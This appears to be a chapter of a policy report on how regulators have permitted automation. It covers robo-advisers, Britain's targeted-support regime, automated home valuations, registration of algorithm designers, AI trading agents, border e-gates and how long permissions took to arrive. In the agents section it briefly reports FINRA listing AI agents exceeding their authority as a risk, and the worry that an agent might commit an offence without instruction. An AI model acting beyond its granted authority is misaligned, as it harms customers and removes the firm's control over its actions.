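On 23 February 2017, seven years after Betterment's launch, the SEC (2017) published guidance for robo-advisers, which it described as registered advisers offering services "with often limited human interaction". According to *SEC Weighs in on Robo-Advisers*, a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the guidance covered disclosure, suitability and compliance programmes. SEC staff wanted firms to explain how the algorithm worked, ask enough questions to give suitable advice, and deal with contradictory answers. They also suggested testing the code before and after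 launch. The guidance set no pass mark and didn't create a new licence.

In April 2016 the Massachusetts securities regulator issued a statement doubting that a fully automated adviser could meet its duties to clients. But the statement applied to firms registered with the state, and the large automated advisers had registered with the SEC.

Australia also adapted its ordinary licence to digital advice. In August 2016 its securities regulator told firms offering such advice that at least one responsible manager had to meet the training standards for human advisers. Someone at the firm also had to understand the algorithm, and the firm had to review the advice regularly. A firm could therefore advise any number of customers with only one manager trained to the human standard.

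### Britain's targeted support

Britain recently created a permission for advice that falls short of a full personal recommendation. Under this permission, called "targeted support", a firm defines a group of customers with something in common, such as large savings held in cash, and makes the same suggestion to all of them. Only about 9% of British adults use traditional financial advice, according to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI commissioned by the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms.

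The FCA first announced the idea of targeted support in December 2023. According to its *Supporting consumers’ pensions and investment decisions* (2025), the board made the final rules on 26 February 2026, applications opened on 2 March, and the regime began on 6 April. The process took about 28 months from proposal to start. Linklaters' *Target Support is coming* notes that even firms that already hold other permissions must apply for this one.

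The evidence standard for targeted support is unusually easy to meet. *FCA confirms introduction of targeted support from spring 2026* (Investment International, 2025) reports that a firm needs reasonable grounds to believe its support will leave the client better off than no support. The firm doesn't have to show that the suggestion is as good as a human adviser's. Fairly basic software could meet this standard for someone with £50,000 in an account paying almost no interest, even if a human adviser would have suggested something better. *FCA's targeted support rules set to take effect from April 2026* (Baxter, 2025) reports that the FCA expects at least 18 million people to use the service within a decade.

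The regime was designed around groups of people just as language models became able to tailor suggestions to one person. Regulated firms told the Mills Review that the rules stop them from offering such tailored suggestions, while a general chatbot can come close to doing so without any permission. Mills recommends watching this boundary and possibly letting firms personalise more as AI makes fewer errors. If the FCA agrees, changing an existing permission could matter more than creating any new licence for AI.

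### Valuing a house without an appraiser

Home valuation is the only one of these cases in which American law reserves the work for licensed people. Inflated valuations contributed to the collapse of many savings banks in the 1980s, and Congress responded in 1989 with a law requiring a state-licensed or certified appraiser for many mortgages involving federally regulated lenders.

Bank regulators could exempt smaller loans from the requirement for a licensed appraisal. They set the threshold at $100,000 in the early 1990s and raised it to $250,000 in 1994, then to $400,000 for home loans in 2019. Below the threshold, a bank needs only an "evaluation", which an unlicensed person can prepare using an automated valuation model. These models estimate a home's price from recent sales and the property's features.

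The 2019 increase did not quite keep up with inflation. Consumer prices had risen by roughly 73% since 1994, so the old limit would have been about $430,000 in 2019 money, slightly more than the new one. The increase is therefore weak evidence of deregulation or of a big step towards automation.

Mortgages sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are exempt from the bank rule whatever their size. These two government-controlled companies buy a large share of American home loans and set their own valuation requirements. In 2016 and 2017 they introduced a new generation of appraisal waivers, first for refinancing and then for some purchases. Their software compares the lender's estimate of the home's value with its own data. If the estimate looks reasonable and the loan is otherwise low-risk, the lender can skip the appraisal.

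Appraisal waivers began with borrowers who had a lot of equity, which made the accuracy of the valuation software less important. If a borrower owes $240,000 on a house valued at $400,000, the house could be worth 40% less than the estimate and still cover the debt. In late 2024 the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac announced that the limit on waivers for purchase loans would rise from 80% of the home's value to 90%. This cut the margin for error on the largest eligible loans from 20% to 10%, so the software has to be more accurate to protect the lender equally well.

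Congress also asked for quality standards for the models themselves in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. Six agencies had to agree on a rule. They proposed one in 2023 and published the final version in August 2024. It took effect on 1 October 2025 (Mayer Brown, *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note*, 2025), more than 15 years after the law was passed.

The Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024) requires lenders and companies that package mortgages for investors to have controls that:

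- ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates
- protect against manipulated data
- seek to avoid conflicts of interest
- test and review random samples
- comply with anti-discrimination law

Each institution designs its own controls, and the rule doesn't set a percentage for a "high level of confidence". Two lenders could use the same model with different error limits and both comply.

Lenders used automated valuation models throughout the 15-year wait for the rule, so the delay did little to hold them back. Regulators kept reducing the number of loans that needed a licensed appraiser, but never declared software equal to one. Someone tracking only whether a valuation program had been licensed would have missed this change. The same could happen in other professions if legislators find it easier to narrow the work reserved for license holders than to decide who is qualified to do it.

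### Registering the people who build trading programs

Trading algorithms spread among American brokers without a licence of their own. The broker and its human traders had to register, but the programmer who wrote a strategy often did not. As software took over from traders, people outside the registration system made more of the important decisions.

In March 2015, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers under the SEC, proposed closing that gap. It hoped registration would reduce misconduct linked to algorithmic trading, according to The Hedge Fund Journal's *New FINRA Registration Requirement for Algo Traders*. The SEC approved the rule on 7 April 2016, and it took effect in January 2017.

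FINRA's rule covers people primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly changing an algorithmic trading strategy. They must pass the same examination as securities traders and complete continuing education. Not every programmer needs to register, but according to Mondaq's *FINRA to Expand Registration Requirements for Developers of Algorithmic Trading Strategies*, FINRA wanted each firm to identify at least one person who understood and was responsible for both the strategy and its code.

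Moving the licence to the builder gives the regulator someone to question, retrain or ban. But the examination tests knowledge of the securities rules, and someone who knows them can still write a faulty program. The method also depends on a strategy having identifiable designers. If a broker connects a general language model to the market, the people who trained it probably work for another company and never designed a trading strategy.

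### Agents that advise and trade

Anyone may invest their own money without a licence, just as anyone may represent themselves in court. An AI agent that trades for its user could therefore count as the user's own tool, but its maker could also count as an adviser or broker that should register. American regulators have not clearly distinguished the two cases.

On 23 June 2026 two House Democrats, Foster and Sherman (2026), and six colleagues wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. They noted that retail brokers had begun letting customers' AI agents make investment decisions and trade shares, and asked what protections applied. Three months later the broker Robinhood offered millions of users trading agents, with a choice of OpenAI or Anthropic models, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026).

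Atkins has rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new set of regulations. FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets* reports that he did raise the possibility of rules on when trading software counts as a broker. Brian Daly, who heads the SEC's investment management division, has encouraged funds to let investors question a language model about fund documents. Even for that modest use, he asked whether the model would need to register as an adviser and how the SEC would supervise it, according to Mondaq's *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation and Industry Dialogue*.

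FINRA holds brokers responsible for complying with its rules whatever technology they use, as Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) explains. In January 2026, FINRA published observations on AI agents, including ones that devise strategies and execute trades. Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) lists agents exceeding their authority among the risks. FINRA hasn't banned these AI agents or required a separate test for them.

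Britain's regulator, the FCA, has been more explicit. It warned on 24 November 2026 that companies may need authorisation once their agents move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, and that calling themselves technology providers does not exempt them (Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). Activities that could require authorisation include payment services, credit broking and financial advice (Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*).

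The FCA also expects some products to need permission at launch and others to need it only later, as they add features. A budgeting assistant might start by explaining a customer's spending, then recommend a savings account, then move the money. Each step could be a routine software update, but the last could make it illegal for the company to operate without authorisation. Such a product might therefore not need permission until years after its launch.

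Regulated British firms and the senior managers in charge remain responsible for AI the firms buy from others. Mills thinks this system works well while software helps people decide, but comes under strain once software prepares actions for approval or acts continuously within set limits. In July 2026 he recommended that the FCA complete a review of general-purpose models outside its authority within three to six months, which means by January 2027 at the latest. The review may be the best early sign of whether Britain will extend its rules to chatbots that give advice but don't move money.

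### When harm comes first

The obvious objection to licensing firms is that the regulator may learn that software is unsafe only after it has hurt someone, as has happened in well-documented cases.

In late July 2012, the broker Knight Capital installed new trading code in stages, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. On 1 August, the new system accidentally switched on an obsolete function that was still on that server. In about 45 minutes, Knight sent millions of unwanted orders and lost more than $460 million. Its systems had sent 97 internal emails referring to the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The SEC fined the company $12 million in October 2013 for inadequate controls.

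Testing the program once before approval might not have prevented this, because the error arose during an update. FINRA's later examination for designers probably wouldn't have either. Controls that stopped trading after an unusual loss would have helped much more, and an SEC rule already required brokers to have such controls. Knight's failure is therefore better evidence for checking that firms follow existing rules than for licensing each program.

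Automated advisers have caused less visible problems. In 2018 the SEC fined Wealthfront $250,000 after it told customers it would watch for trades that could cancel a tax benefit, but didn't. Such trades occurred in at least 31% of the accounts enrolled in the service. A test on a few hundred accounts before launch would almost certainly have revealed the problem.

Charles Schwab paid $187 million in 2022 to settle SEC charges over its automated advice service, without admitting or denying the findings. The service kept part of each customer's portfolio in cash, which earned money for Schwab's bank. The SEC found that Schwab's own analysis showed this would leave customers worse off in most market conditions, and that Schwab didn't tell them. An accuracy test would not have found a fault, because the software did what Schwab designed it to do. The penalty came seven years after the conduct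 began.

In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. She alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for unfair effects, and that one factor, the average default rate at an applicant's college, disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. People who are refused a loan see only their own result, so individual complaints are unlikely to reveal such a pattern.

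These cases support the objection but don't settle it, because they are only the failures that regulators found, and nobody has a comparable count of losses caused by human advisers and loan officers doing the same work. The SEC also brought its "AI washing" cases, described in PLANADVISER's *What Can the SEC Do With AI*, against companies for exaggerating their use of AI, not for software failures.

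Harm in finance is also easier to undo than harm in medicine or aviation, because a firm can usually repay lost money. That makes it more reasonable to allow a product first and punish failures later. This argument is weaker for someone who lost a house or retired poor because of bad advice, and it fails if the firm can't pay. Knight survived its 45-minute trading failure only because investors put in $400 million within days.

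AI agents could make that safeguard less reliable. Many firms may rent the same few models, and Mills warns that a single fault or change could affect all of them at once. A broker's capital can cover an isolated mistake, but if a thousand small companies made the same mistake together, they might have little to repay customers with. Punishment may also be harder to impose, because many securities offences require proof of intent. Hall, in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, asks what could replace that proof if an agent commits an offence without any person having told it to. Regulators could respond by requiring more capital or insurance from firms that use agents, which would let large banks continue while keeping many start-ups out.

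## Border control: how e-gates took over decisions made by officers

An e-gate is an automatic barrier that checks a traveller's passport and face, then either opens or sends the traveller to an officer. Border officers are civil servants and hold no professional licence, but British law once reserved decisions about admitting visitors for them, much as it reserves most prescribing for doctors. Software now makes many of those decisions without an officer checking each one. Neal (2022), then chief inspector of borders and immigration, reports in *An inspection of ePassport gates* that British gates handled more than 58 million passengers in 2019, far more cases than any medical or legal pilot has produced.

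Many of those passengers were British or Irish citizens, who need no permission to enter, so the gate only had to confirm who they were. Most foreign visitors need "leave to enter", which an officer may refuse, and the government had to change the law before a machine could grant it.

### What the gate checks

1. The gate reads the passport's printed photo page, which supplies the key to its chip.
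2. It checks the digital signature that the issuing country put on the chip's data. Changing the stored photo would invalidate the signature.
3. A camera compares the traveller's face with the stored photo and checks for tricks such as holding up a picture.
4. The system searches government watchlists for the traveller's details.
5. The gate opens, or it refers the traveller to an officer.

The government's guidance on *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*, updated in November 2026, says some travellers also need an online permission.

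One officer handles referrals at a nearby desk. Another watches up to ten gates on a screen for misuse, such as two people going through together. At larger airports, a "roving officer" also checks the queue for trafficked children and other people at risk. None of them decides whether each passenger may enter, so this use of e-gates is autonomous.

### Two kinds of error

The face comparison produces a similarity score, and the gate opens only if the score is above a set threshold. Raising the threshold makes the gate less likely to admit someone carrying another person's passport (a false acceptance) but more likely to send the rightful holder to an officer (a false rejection).

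Suppose 20,000 people use an airport's e-gates each day, and two of them carry someone else's passport. The scores and error rates are invented, but the first row is close to what the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, expected from new software.

| Threshold (out of 100) | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Rightful holders referred each day | Average time between impostors admitted |
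|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 14 years |
| 80 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 200 | 137 years |

At two minutes per referral, the higher threshold would take six more hours of officers' time a day to stop roughly one impostor every 15 years. The benefit may be larger than that, because tests often measure false acceptance by comparing random strangers, while a real impostor would choose the passport of someone who looks similar. If one lookalike in 20 could pass at a threshold of 70, an impostor would get through every ten days.

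The Home Office's figure for the new software's false acceptance rate is uncertain by a factor of ten. A document that Neal's inspectors saw gave the rate as "0.01% (1 in 100,000 imposter attempts)", but 0.01% is 1 in 10,000.

Developers can collect this kind of evidence easily. By the 3/n rule, showing a false acceptance rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 comparisons without an error, and photos of 300 people make 44,850 pairs. Because the pairs share faces, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests, but adding more photos is easy and the tests harm nobody. A company that renews prescriptions has no similarly easy way to find rare harms.

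Gates in airports refer many more people to officers than the 0.1% in the table. The Home Office aims to refer fewer than 8% of passengers, and according to its guidance, up to 75% of rejections are for failed face matches. A gate could therefore meet the target even if about 6% of its passengers failed the face check. Some fail because they are wearing masks. Children aged 12 to 17 fail most often, probably because their faces change so much after their passport photo is taken.

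### How permission spread

| Date | Who could use British gates |
|---|---|
| 2008 | British, other European Economic Area (EEA) and Swiss adults, starting at Manchester and Stansted |
| 2010 | Visitors whom an officer had approved in advance, under a new legal power |
| 2017 | Children aged 12 to 17 from the original countries, with an adult |
| 2019 | Visitors from seven more countries, without an officer's approval |
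| 2023 | Accompanied children aged 10 and 11 |
| July 2026 | Accompanied children aged 8 and 9, if at least 120 cm tall |

The order from the Home Office (2010) let an officer authorise a traveller in advance, for up to two years, and the gate then granted entry on each visit. This is like a doctor approving a dosing rule once and letting software apply it. The Home Office later used gates for a scheme that frequent travellers paid to join.

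The bigger legal change was the *Immigration (Leave to Enter and Remain) (Amendment) Order 2019* (2019), which let visitors from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United States obtain entry just by passing through a gate. The government put a draft before Parliament in December 2018, and a minister signed the order on 18 February 2019. Neal dates the opening to 20 April, but the staff guidance he lists describes a small technical test that month and points to a full opening on 20 May. Either way, the legal step took less than six months, although it came more than ten years after the first gates.

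Policy seems to have delayed this extension for longer than technology did. The Home Office hadn't changed the gates' face-matching algorithm since 2013, so better software doesn't explain the timing. By June 2018, more than 83,000 people from the seven countries had joined the paid scheme, so the government had experience with such travellers.

The algorithm may still have been less accurate for some of the new users. A senior manager told inspectors that older algorithms relied on European data with less ethnic diversity, and that the problem had become more noticeable as more nationalities used the gates. The Home Office planned to install a better algorithm, but it had extended permission to use the gates before doing so.

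Brexit changed the gates' legal role again. Until the end of 2020, a French visitor had a right to enter, and the gate confirmed their nationality. An order from the Home Office (2020) then let gates grant leave to enter to EEA and Swiss visitors. This change in the law meant that the same machines began performing a reserved act for millions of people.

Australia started earlier, installing its first SmartGate kiosk at Sydney in November 2002, according to papers from the Parliament of Australia, and testing the system on Qantas aircrew. According to a presentation at the International Biometric Performance Testing Conference (2016), this trial covered 3,900 people, took five photos of each and used carefully controlled light, but still wrongly rejected about 2% of them. The presentation quotes the verdict "This isn't scalable". Trials ended in June 2005. Regular installations began in Brisbane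 in August 2007 and ended in Darwin in May 2011, according to ANAO, the national audit office.

At first, only Australian and New Zealand adults with electronic passports could use Australia's e-gates. Planners had forecast 10.84 million users for 2010–11, but by 2008 installation and use were behind schedule, according to ZDNet's *SmartGate misses expectations*. Australian Customs would not disclose the gates' false rejection rate, so outsiders couldn't check how much the software had improved since the trial.

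The European Union has kept a larger formal role for officers. Its Entry/Exit System replaces passport stamps by recording the faces, fingerprints and travel dates of short-term visitors from outside the EU. The EU legislated for the system in 2017 and began using it in October 2025. By summer 2026, Family Traveller (2026) was telling British families to expect the checks when they entered the Schengen area. EU law lets these visitors use self-service machines and gates, but a border guard monitors the results and authorises entry or orders further checks. Formally, the guard approves each case, but in practice this may mean only glancing at a screen.

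### The questions a gate doesn't ask

An officer can ask visitors why they have come, where they will stay and how they will pay for the trip. British officials call this "intentions testing", which the gates don't do. The 2019 order therefore removed this test for most visitors from the seven countries and automated the rest of the decision.

Refusals of people from those countries fell. In August 2019, the month with the largest change, officers refused 1.1 per 10,000 arrivals, down from 2.8 a year earlier. Referrals of these nationalities to counter-terrorism officers fell by 48% in 2019, compared with 5% for all nationalities. These figures don't measure harm, because some of the people who got in might have broken the rules, while officers might have refused others unfairly.

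The Home Office had told ministers to expect fewer refusals and considered the risk low. It also pointed out that total refusals at the border rose by 6% in 2019, perhaps because officers had more time for riskier passengers. Using officers this way is reasonable, but the Home Office didn't have to show that a gate catches everyone an officer would. That is a much looser standard than the equivalent level of safety that European regulators demand for airliners with fewer pilots.

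Officers still use this kind of judgment often. Officials recorded 18,279 refusals among 59 million foreign arrivals in 2025, according to *An inspection of refusals and cancellations of permission to enter the UK* (Tuckett, 2026). Of the refusals with a recorded reason, 53% were made because an officer doubted that the person was a genuine visitor. The records are poor, with one removal dated 1016, and the total includes stowaways and people who chose to turn back. The Home Office told Tuckett that it was still analysing the effect of less questioning and had not yet measured it.

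From 2019, short-term students from the seven countries still needed an officer to stamp their passports, but the gates couldn't distinguish them from tourists. The Home Office estimated that as many as 85,000 might use the gates by mistake. By July 2019, about 100 had had to leave the country and return to get the right permission. In December 2020 the government changed the rule rather than the gates, moving courses of up to six months into the visitor rules so that these students could use the gates legally.

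### What inspectors found

In 2017 Border Force, the agency that runs passport control, doubled the number of gates one officer could monitor from five to ten. Its guidance recommends 30-minute shifts at the screen and sets a maximum of an hour, but officers told inspectors that they sometimes worked for three hours. The Home Office accepted a recommendation to enforce the limit and later marked it as closed. When inspectors returned in May 2023, they found that one officer at Stansted had been watching for an hour and 45 minutes and another at Luton for almost two hours (Neal, 2024, *A re-inspection of ePassport gates*).

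Stansted also had only one roving officer for 30 open gates, and staff said there was sometimes none. Guidance recommends at least two when an airport has more than ten gates. Having enough officers matters more as younger children become eligible to use the gates. When a committee of MPs debated the latest reduction in the minimum age, the minister didn't know whether the government had consulted the anti-slavery commissioner, according to Hansard's *Draft Immigration (Leave to Enter and Remain) (Amendment) Order 2026* (2026).

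The Home Office gave inspectors records of 60 incidents since 2018 in which gates let people through by mistake, mostly because of equipment failures. That is fewer than about one per million passengers. But officials can record only the mistakes they notice, and they would probably not notice an impostor who fooled the camera. In 2023 inspectors saw a gate's exit doors stick open at Stansted. An officer left the monitoring desk, against the guidance, and stopped the next passenger in time.

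Many unnecessary referrals came from bad records. The gates kept referring some EU citizens who had permission to live in Britain because an earlier, unsuccessful application was still on file, a problem that a better face-matching algorithm would not have fixed. Stansted needed six officers at its referrals desks during the 2023 visit, largely because of these referrals. In October 2025 the Home Office issued instructions for removing outdated entries, but staff were still complaining about the entries when Tuckett's inspectors visited.

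Managers also lost information that could have shown such patterns when the computer system changed in 2021. Before then, they could see how many referrals came from failed face matches, unreadable passports or passengers using the gate incorrectly. Afterwards, their weekly report gave little more than totals. The Home Office accepted five of Neal's six new recommendations in full and one in part, according to its *Response to the re-inspection of ePassport gates*.

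On the evening of 7 May 2024, a network fault stopped more than 270 e-gates for over four hours (TTG, a travel trade publication). The Home Office had told inspectors that a failure of every gate in the country was highly unlikely because it installs them in separate banks of five, but the banks depended on the same network. It was the second failure in two weeks, The Independent reported, and another had disrupted a holiday weekend the previous May.

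Officers checked everyone by hand until the gates were working again, and queues were long. That fallback depends on having enough trained officers. If Border Force employs fewer of them as automation spreads, the next failure will be harder to manage. A hospital that stopped employing people to review prescriptions would face the same problem.

### Why permission came more easily than in medicine

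The Home Office bought the gates, ran them, proposed the legal changes and controlled the face-matching threshold. It would get both the savings and the blame for any failures. A private company, by contrast, has to persuade a regulator that gains little if the product works and may face criticism if it fails. A national health service is closer to the border case, because the state would save money on staff. Even in Britain, though, separate bodies license doctors and regulate medical devices.

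Queues put direct pressure on the department that could change the rules. In 2016 Border Force expected passenger numbers to grow by 5% a year and its workforce to shrink by 11% by 2020, which implies 37% more passengers per officer in four years. Border Force told the Home Office's investment committee that automation was the only realistic option. Airports also wanted shorter queues, and by April 2020 seven operators had spent £8 million on 50 gates. Patients also wait for doctors, but medical boards aren't responsible for managing those waits.

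An e-gate can refer a doubtful case to an officer a few metres away, and a wrongly rejected passenger usually loses only minutes. Software can also refer cases to doctors and lawyers, so private professions have some of this safeguard, but the customer may have to pay a fee and wait several days. An airliner with no pilot has nobody on board to take over.

Referral also doesn't catch false acceptances. When a gate wrongly admits a visitor, the harm usually falls on the public, and there may be no identifiable victim to complain or sue, whereas a patient who gets the wrong drug can do both. Many border officers believed the gates were meant to cut their jobs, but they had less power to resist than doctors do because no board of officers licenses their competitors.

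The same arrangement left outside oversight weak. The Home Office refused to give its own inspector the targets it used to judge the gates' supplier, and it could reject his recommendations. A company asking to automate prescriptions would probably have to disclose much more before a medical board trusted it.

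## Measuring how long past permissions took

Once a product could pass a regulator's test, permission usually followed within a few years, often within months. Routine use generally took longer, and in some cases never happened. The table compares ten permissions with two cases still open. Where the date of a successful test is unknown, "by" marks the latest possible date.

| Change | Capability date | Permission date | Routine use or other outcome | What the applicant had to show | Who decided |
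|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-pilot jets (US) | 1965 | 1965 | After 1980 | Manageable workload | FAA |
| Automatic landing in fog (UK) | About 1972 | 1972 | Mid-1970s, on one fleet | Accurate landings and protection against failures | Aviation regulator |
| Twin-engine flights two hours from an airport (US) | Early 1980s | 1985 | By about 2000 | Few engine shutdowns | FAA |
| AutoPap, for cervical smears (US) | By 1998 | 1998 | Limited; laboratories preferred a rival | At least as many abnormal slides found as in ordinary reading | FDA |
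| Sedasys, for sedation (US) | About 2008 | 2013 | Withdrawn in 2016 | Smaller drops in oxygen than with ordinary sedation | FDA |
| MiniMed 670G, for insulin (US) | 2016 | 2016 | Automated dosing later became standard | Three months of safe home use | FDA |
| IDx-DR, for eye disease (US) | By 2018 | 2018 | Still rare in 2023 | Accuracy above preset minimums | FDA |
| Software that writes wills (Texas) | By 1999 | 1999 | Already on sale | A printed warning | Legislature |
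| Automated investment advice (US) | 2010 | 2010 | No agreed date | Registration, with no test of the advice | SEC |
| E-gates for seven more nationalities (UK) | 2013 or earlier | 2019 | 2019 | Low risk, in the Home Office's own judgment | Home Office and Parliament |
| Prescription renewals without review of each case (Utah) | Unknown | Open | None yet | Doctors' agreement in early cases, with no pass mark | State AI office |
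| One pilot in the cruise (Europe) | Not reached by June 2025 | Open | None yet | Equivalent level of safety | EASA |

The permission lags are short partly because they start at the capability date, after any years a company spent designing tests or collecting cases, and because a company with the results it needs normally applies at once. An inventor with a working prototype should therefore expect to wait much longer than most of these lags.

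### When the clock starts, and where

The lag for two-pilot jets was about zero by the strict definition. It was about 18 years if the DC-6's year of lawful two-pilot flights before the 1948 ban counts as the demonstration. Those flights were weak evidence of safety, so regulators had some reason to ask for more. But someone who has just watched impressive software at work has seen the equivalent of the DC-6 flights, so the longer lag is a better guide to how long permission may take.

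The choice of country can affect the measured lag even more. Nurses have prescribed drugs in the United States since the 1960s, according to *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries*. Community nurses in Britain started in 1998, and nurses in the Netherlands and Spain were still waiting for their laws in 2011. Measured from the first American prescriptions, the lag was about three decades in Britain and more than four in the Netherlands. Using the first country to act gives the shortest lag, which is suitable for asking whether any country will act, but not whether a particular one will.

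Forecasters also have to decide whether a narrow permission counts. Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced degrees who diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, in some states only under a doctor's supervision. Fitzgerald Health Education Associates (2015) lists Washington among four states that first gave them full independence in the 1980s. But *Toward a Uniform Classification of Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice Laws* (McMichael and Markowitz, 2020) dates Washington's full independence to January 2006. Until 2001 its nurse practitioners could prescribe hardly any controlled drugs, and for the next four years or so they needed a written agreement with a doctor to prescribe them. The two dates are about 20 years apart, and the only difference is whether full independence has to include controlled drugs. Utah's pilot also excludes controlled drugs, so forecasters could easily disagree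 about software in the same way.

### Cases that are still waiting

A table of completed permissions leaves out applicants who are still waiting. Statisticians call these cases censored, meaning that we know how long the wait has lasted so far but not how long it will last in total. Excluding them makes waits look shorter than they are, because the slowest cases are the most likely to be unfinished.

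The strict permission lag can't include one-pilot airliners because they haven't reached their capability date. To include them, the estimate below measures from the request to the regulator. It covers eight requests and defines permission as whatever the applicant asked for, so it includes the English law firm Garfield even though a lawyer still checks its documents. For the airliners, the measurement starts in 2022, when Airbus presented its design aims, though manufacturers may have approached EASA earlier.

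| Request | Wait in years | Cases waiting just before | Share still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDoc's insulin software | 0.2 | 8 | 7/8 = 88% |
| MiniMed 670G | 0.3 | 7 | 88% × 6/7 = 75% |
| Garfield | 0.7 | 6 | 75% × 5/6 = 63% |
| Utah renewals without review of each case | 1.1, still open | 5 | 63% |
| Douglas DC-9 with two pilots | 2.5 | 4 | 63% × 3/4 = 47% |
| Douglas DC-9-80 with two pilots | 3.0 | 3 | 47% × 2/3 = 31% |
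| One pilot in the cruise | At least 4, still open | 2 | 31% |
| Sedasys | 5 | 1 | 0% |

The Kaplan–Meier estimate tracks the share of cases still waiting for permission. At each permission, that share shrinks by the fraction of waiting cases that got permission. An open case counts as waiting until it was last observed, then leaves without changing the share. The share first falls below half at 2.5 years, which is the median wait. Dropping the two open cases leaves six waits, with a median of 1.6 years.

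The method assumes that an open case has the same prospects as other cases that had waited as long. That is doubtful for the airliner, since EASA wants manufacturers to prove a new cockpit with two pilots first. Whenever permission comes, it can't change the median, because the airliner has already waited longer than 2.5 years, but it could make the longest waits much longer. The 0% in the last row means only that Sedasys had the longest wait of the cases that have ended.

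The choice of cases is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Adding two more insulin programs that the FDA cleared in three months would cut the median from 2.5 years to 0.7, and two more quick approvals would be easy to find among the more than 1,500 devices with AI that the FDA has authorised. Historians and journalists write about disputed permissions, so a sample drawn from their work will have too many slow cases. It will also miss companies that never applied because they expected a refusal, like the manufacturers that had no reason to design a big two-pilot jet while the law required a flight engineer. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

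### The same question in every state

American states provide a better sample, because every legislature has faced the same question of whether to let nurse practitioners practise and prescribe without a doctor's supervision or collaboration. McMichael and Markowitz read each state's statutes and regulations to find when it allowed this. Their data start in 1998, just after Medicare began paying nurse practitioners directly. By then, 8 of the 50 states and the District of Columbia had already allowed it.

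| Period | States waiting at the start | States that acted | Rate per year | Share of the 42 still waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2002 | 42 | 1 | 0.5% | 98% |
| 2003–2007 | 41 | 2 | 1.0% | 93% |
| 2008–2012 | 39 | 5 | 2.6% | 81% |
| 2013–2017 | 34 | 10 | 5.9% | 57% |
| 2018 to May 2022 | 24 | 5 | 4.7% | 45% |

In July 2020, Florida became the 21st of the 42 states to act, so the median wait was 22.5 years. Among the 23 states that had acted by 2022, the median was only 17 years. A forecaster who left out the states that had not yet acted would have underestimated the median wait by more than five years, even with a sample this large.

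Both figures depend on measuring the wait from 1998. This excludes the eight states that acted earlier, which makes the typical wait look longer. It also leaves out the years the other states had already waited, which makes it look shorter. Of all 50 states, the first acted in the 1980s and the 25th in June 2016.

The American Association of Nurse Practitioners (AANP) uses a stricter standard, and its count passed half the states almost six years later, in April 2022, when New York and Kansas brought the total to 26, according to Daily Nurse. By July 2026 the count was 27 states and the District of Columbia, according to *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (Cortigiano, 2026). AANP counts a state only if its law covers all nurse practitioners, according to its *State Practice Environment*, whereas McMichael and Markowitz include Florida, which allows independence only in primary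 care. *Mapping Nurse Practitioners' Scope of Practice Laws* found that 30 states allowed some independent practice in 2019, but only 20 allowed it from a nurse practitioner's first day.

Poor evidence is unlikely to explain most of the wait. McMichael and Markowitz summarise 21 studies of the looser laws, and none of the summaries reports that patients' health got worse. Several report small improvements, such as patients taking their medicines more reliably.

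Permission for pharmacists to give flu shots came much faster. Their first significant programmes began in the mid-1990s. Twenty-two states let them vaccinate adults against flu in 1999, 46 in 2007 and all 50 by June 2009, according to CDC's *Place of Influenza Vaccination Among Adults*. If states acted at a steady pace between 1999 and 2007, the 25th would have done so in about 2000.

| Permission | First states | Half of states | Latest count |
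|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse practitioners working independently | 1980s | 2016 or 2022, depending on the definition | 27 states and DC in July 2026, on the stricter definition |
| Pharmacists giving adults flu shots | Mid-1990s | About 2000 | All 50 states in 2009 |
| Pharmacists vaccinating without a prescriber's authorisation | Unclear | Not by 2016 | 10 states in 2016 |

The date again depends on how broadly the permission is defined. The pharmacy-chain trade association NACDS (2015) says that in May 2015 Georgia became the 50th state to allow pharmacists to give three adult vaccines, almost six years after the last state allowed flu shots. Most states still required a prescriber's authorisation. This was often a standing order, in which a doctor approves vaccinations for a whole group of patients in advance, much as clinicians using UpDoc approve a dosing rule once. Schmit and Penn, in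 *Expanding state laws and a growing role for pharmacists in vaccination services*, found that in 2016 only ten states had laws letting pharmacists vaccinate without a prescriber's authorisation. Five more may have allowed it under vaguely worded laws.

Much of the difference in speed is probably explained by how much income doctors stood to lose. A doctor loses little by giving up flu shots, each of which is a single, brief task, but an independent nurse practitioner can compete for a doctor's whole practice. The two permissions also differ in other ways, including how much training the work requires.

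### From permission to practice

Pharmacists were slow to start giving flu shots after states allowed it. Stores, including pharmacies and supermarkets, gave 5% of adult flu shots in the winter of 1998–99 and 7% in 2006–07, although the number of states allowing pharmacists to give the shots had roughly doubled. The share reached 18.4% in 2010–11, after the swine flu pandemic had brought in more vaccinators. The surveys used different methods, so the exact growth is uncertain.

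*Shooting from the 'Scrip* (Stoecker, 2021) compared states that changed their laws with states that hadn't yet. Explicitly permitting pharmacists to vaccinate raised flu vaccination among people aged 65 and over by 1.4 percentage points, but the effect appeared only two years after the law changed. Laws that let pharmacists give drugs in general had no measurable effect, even though they technically covered vaccines. Pharmacists may have been waiting for a law that named vaccination.

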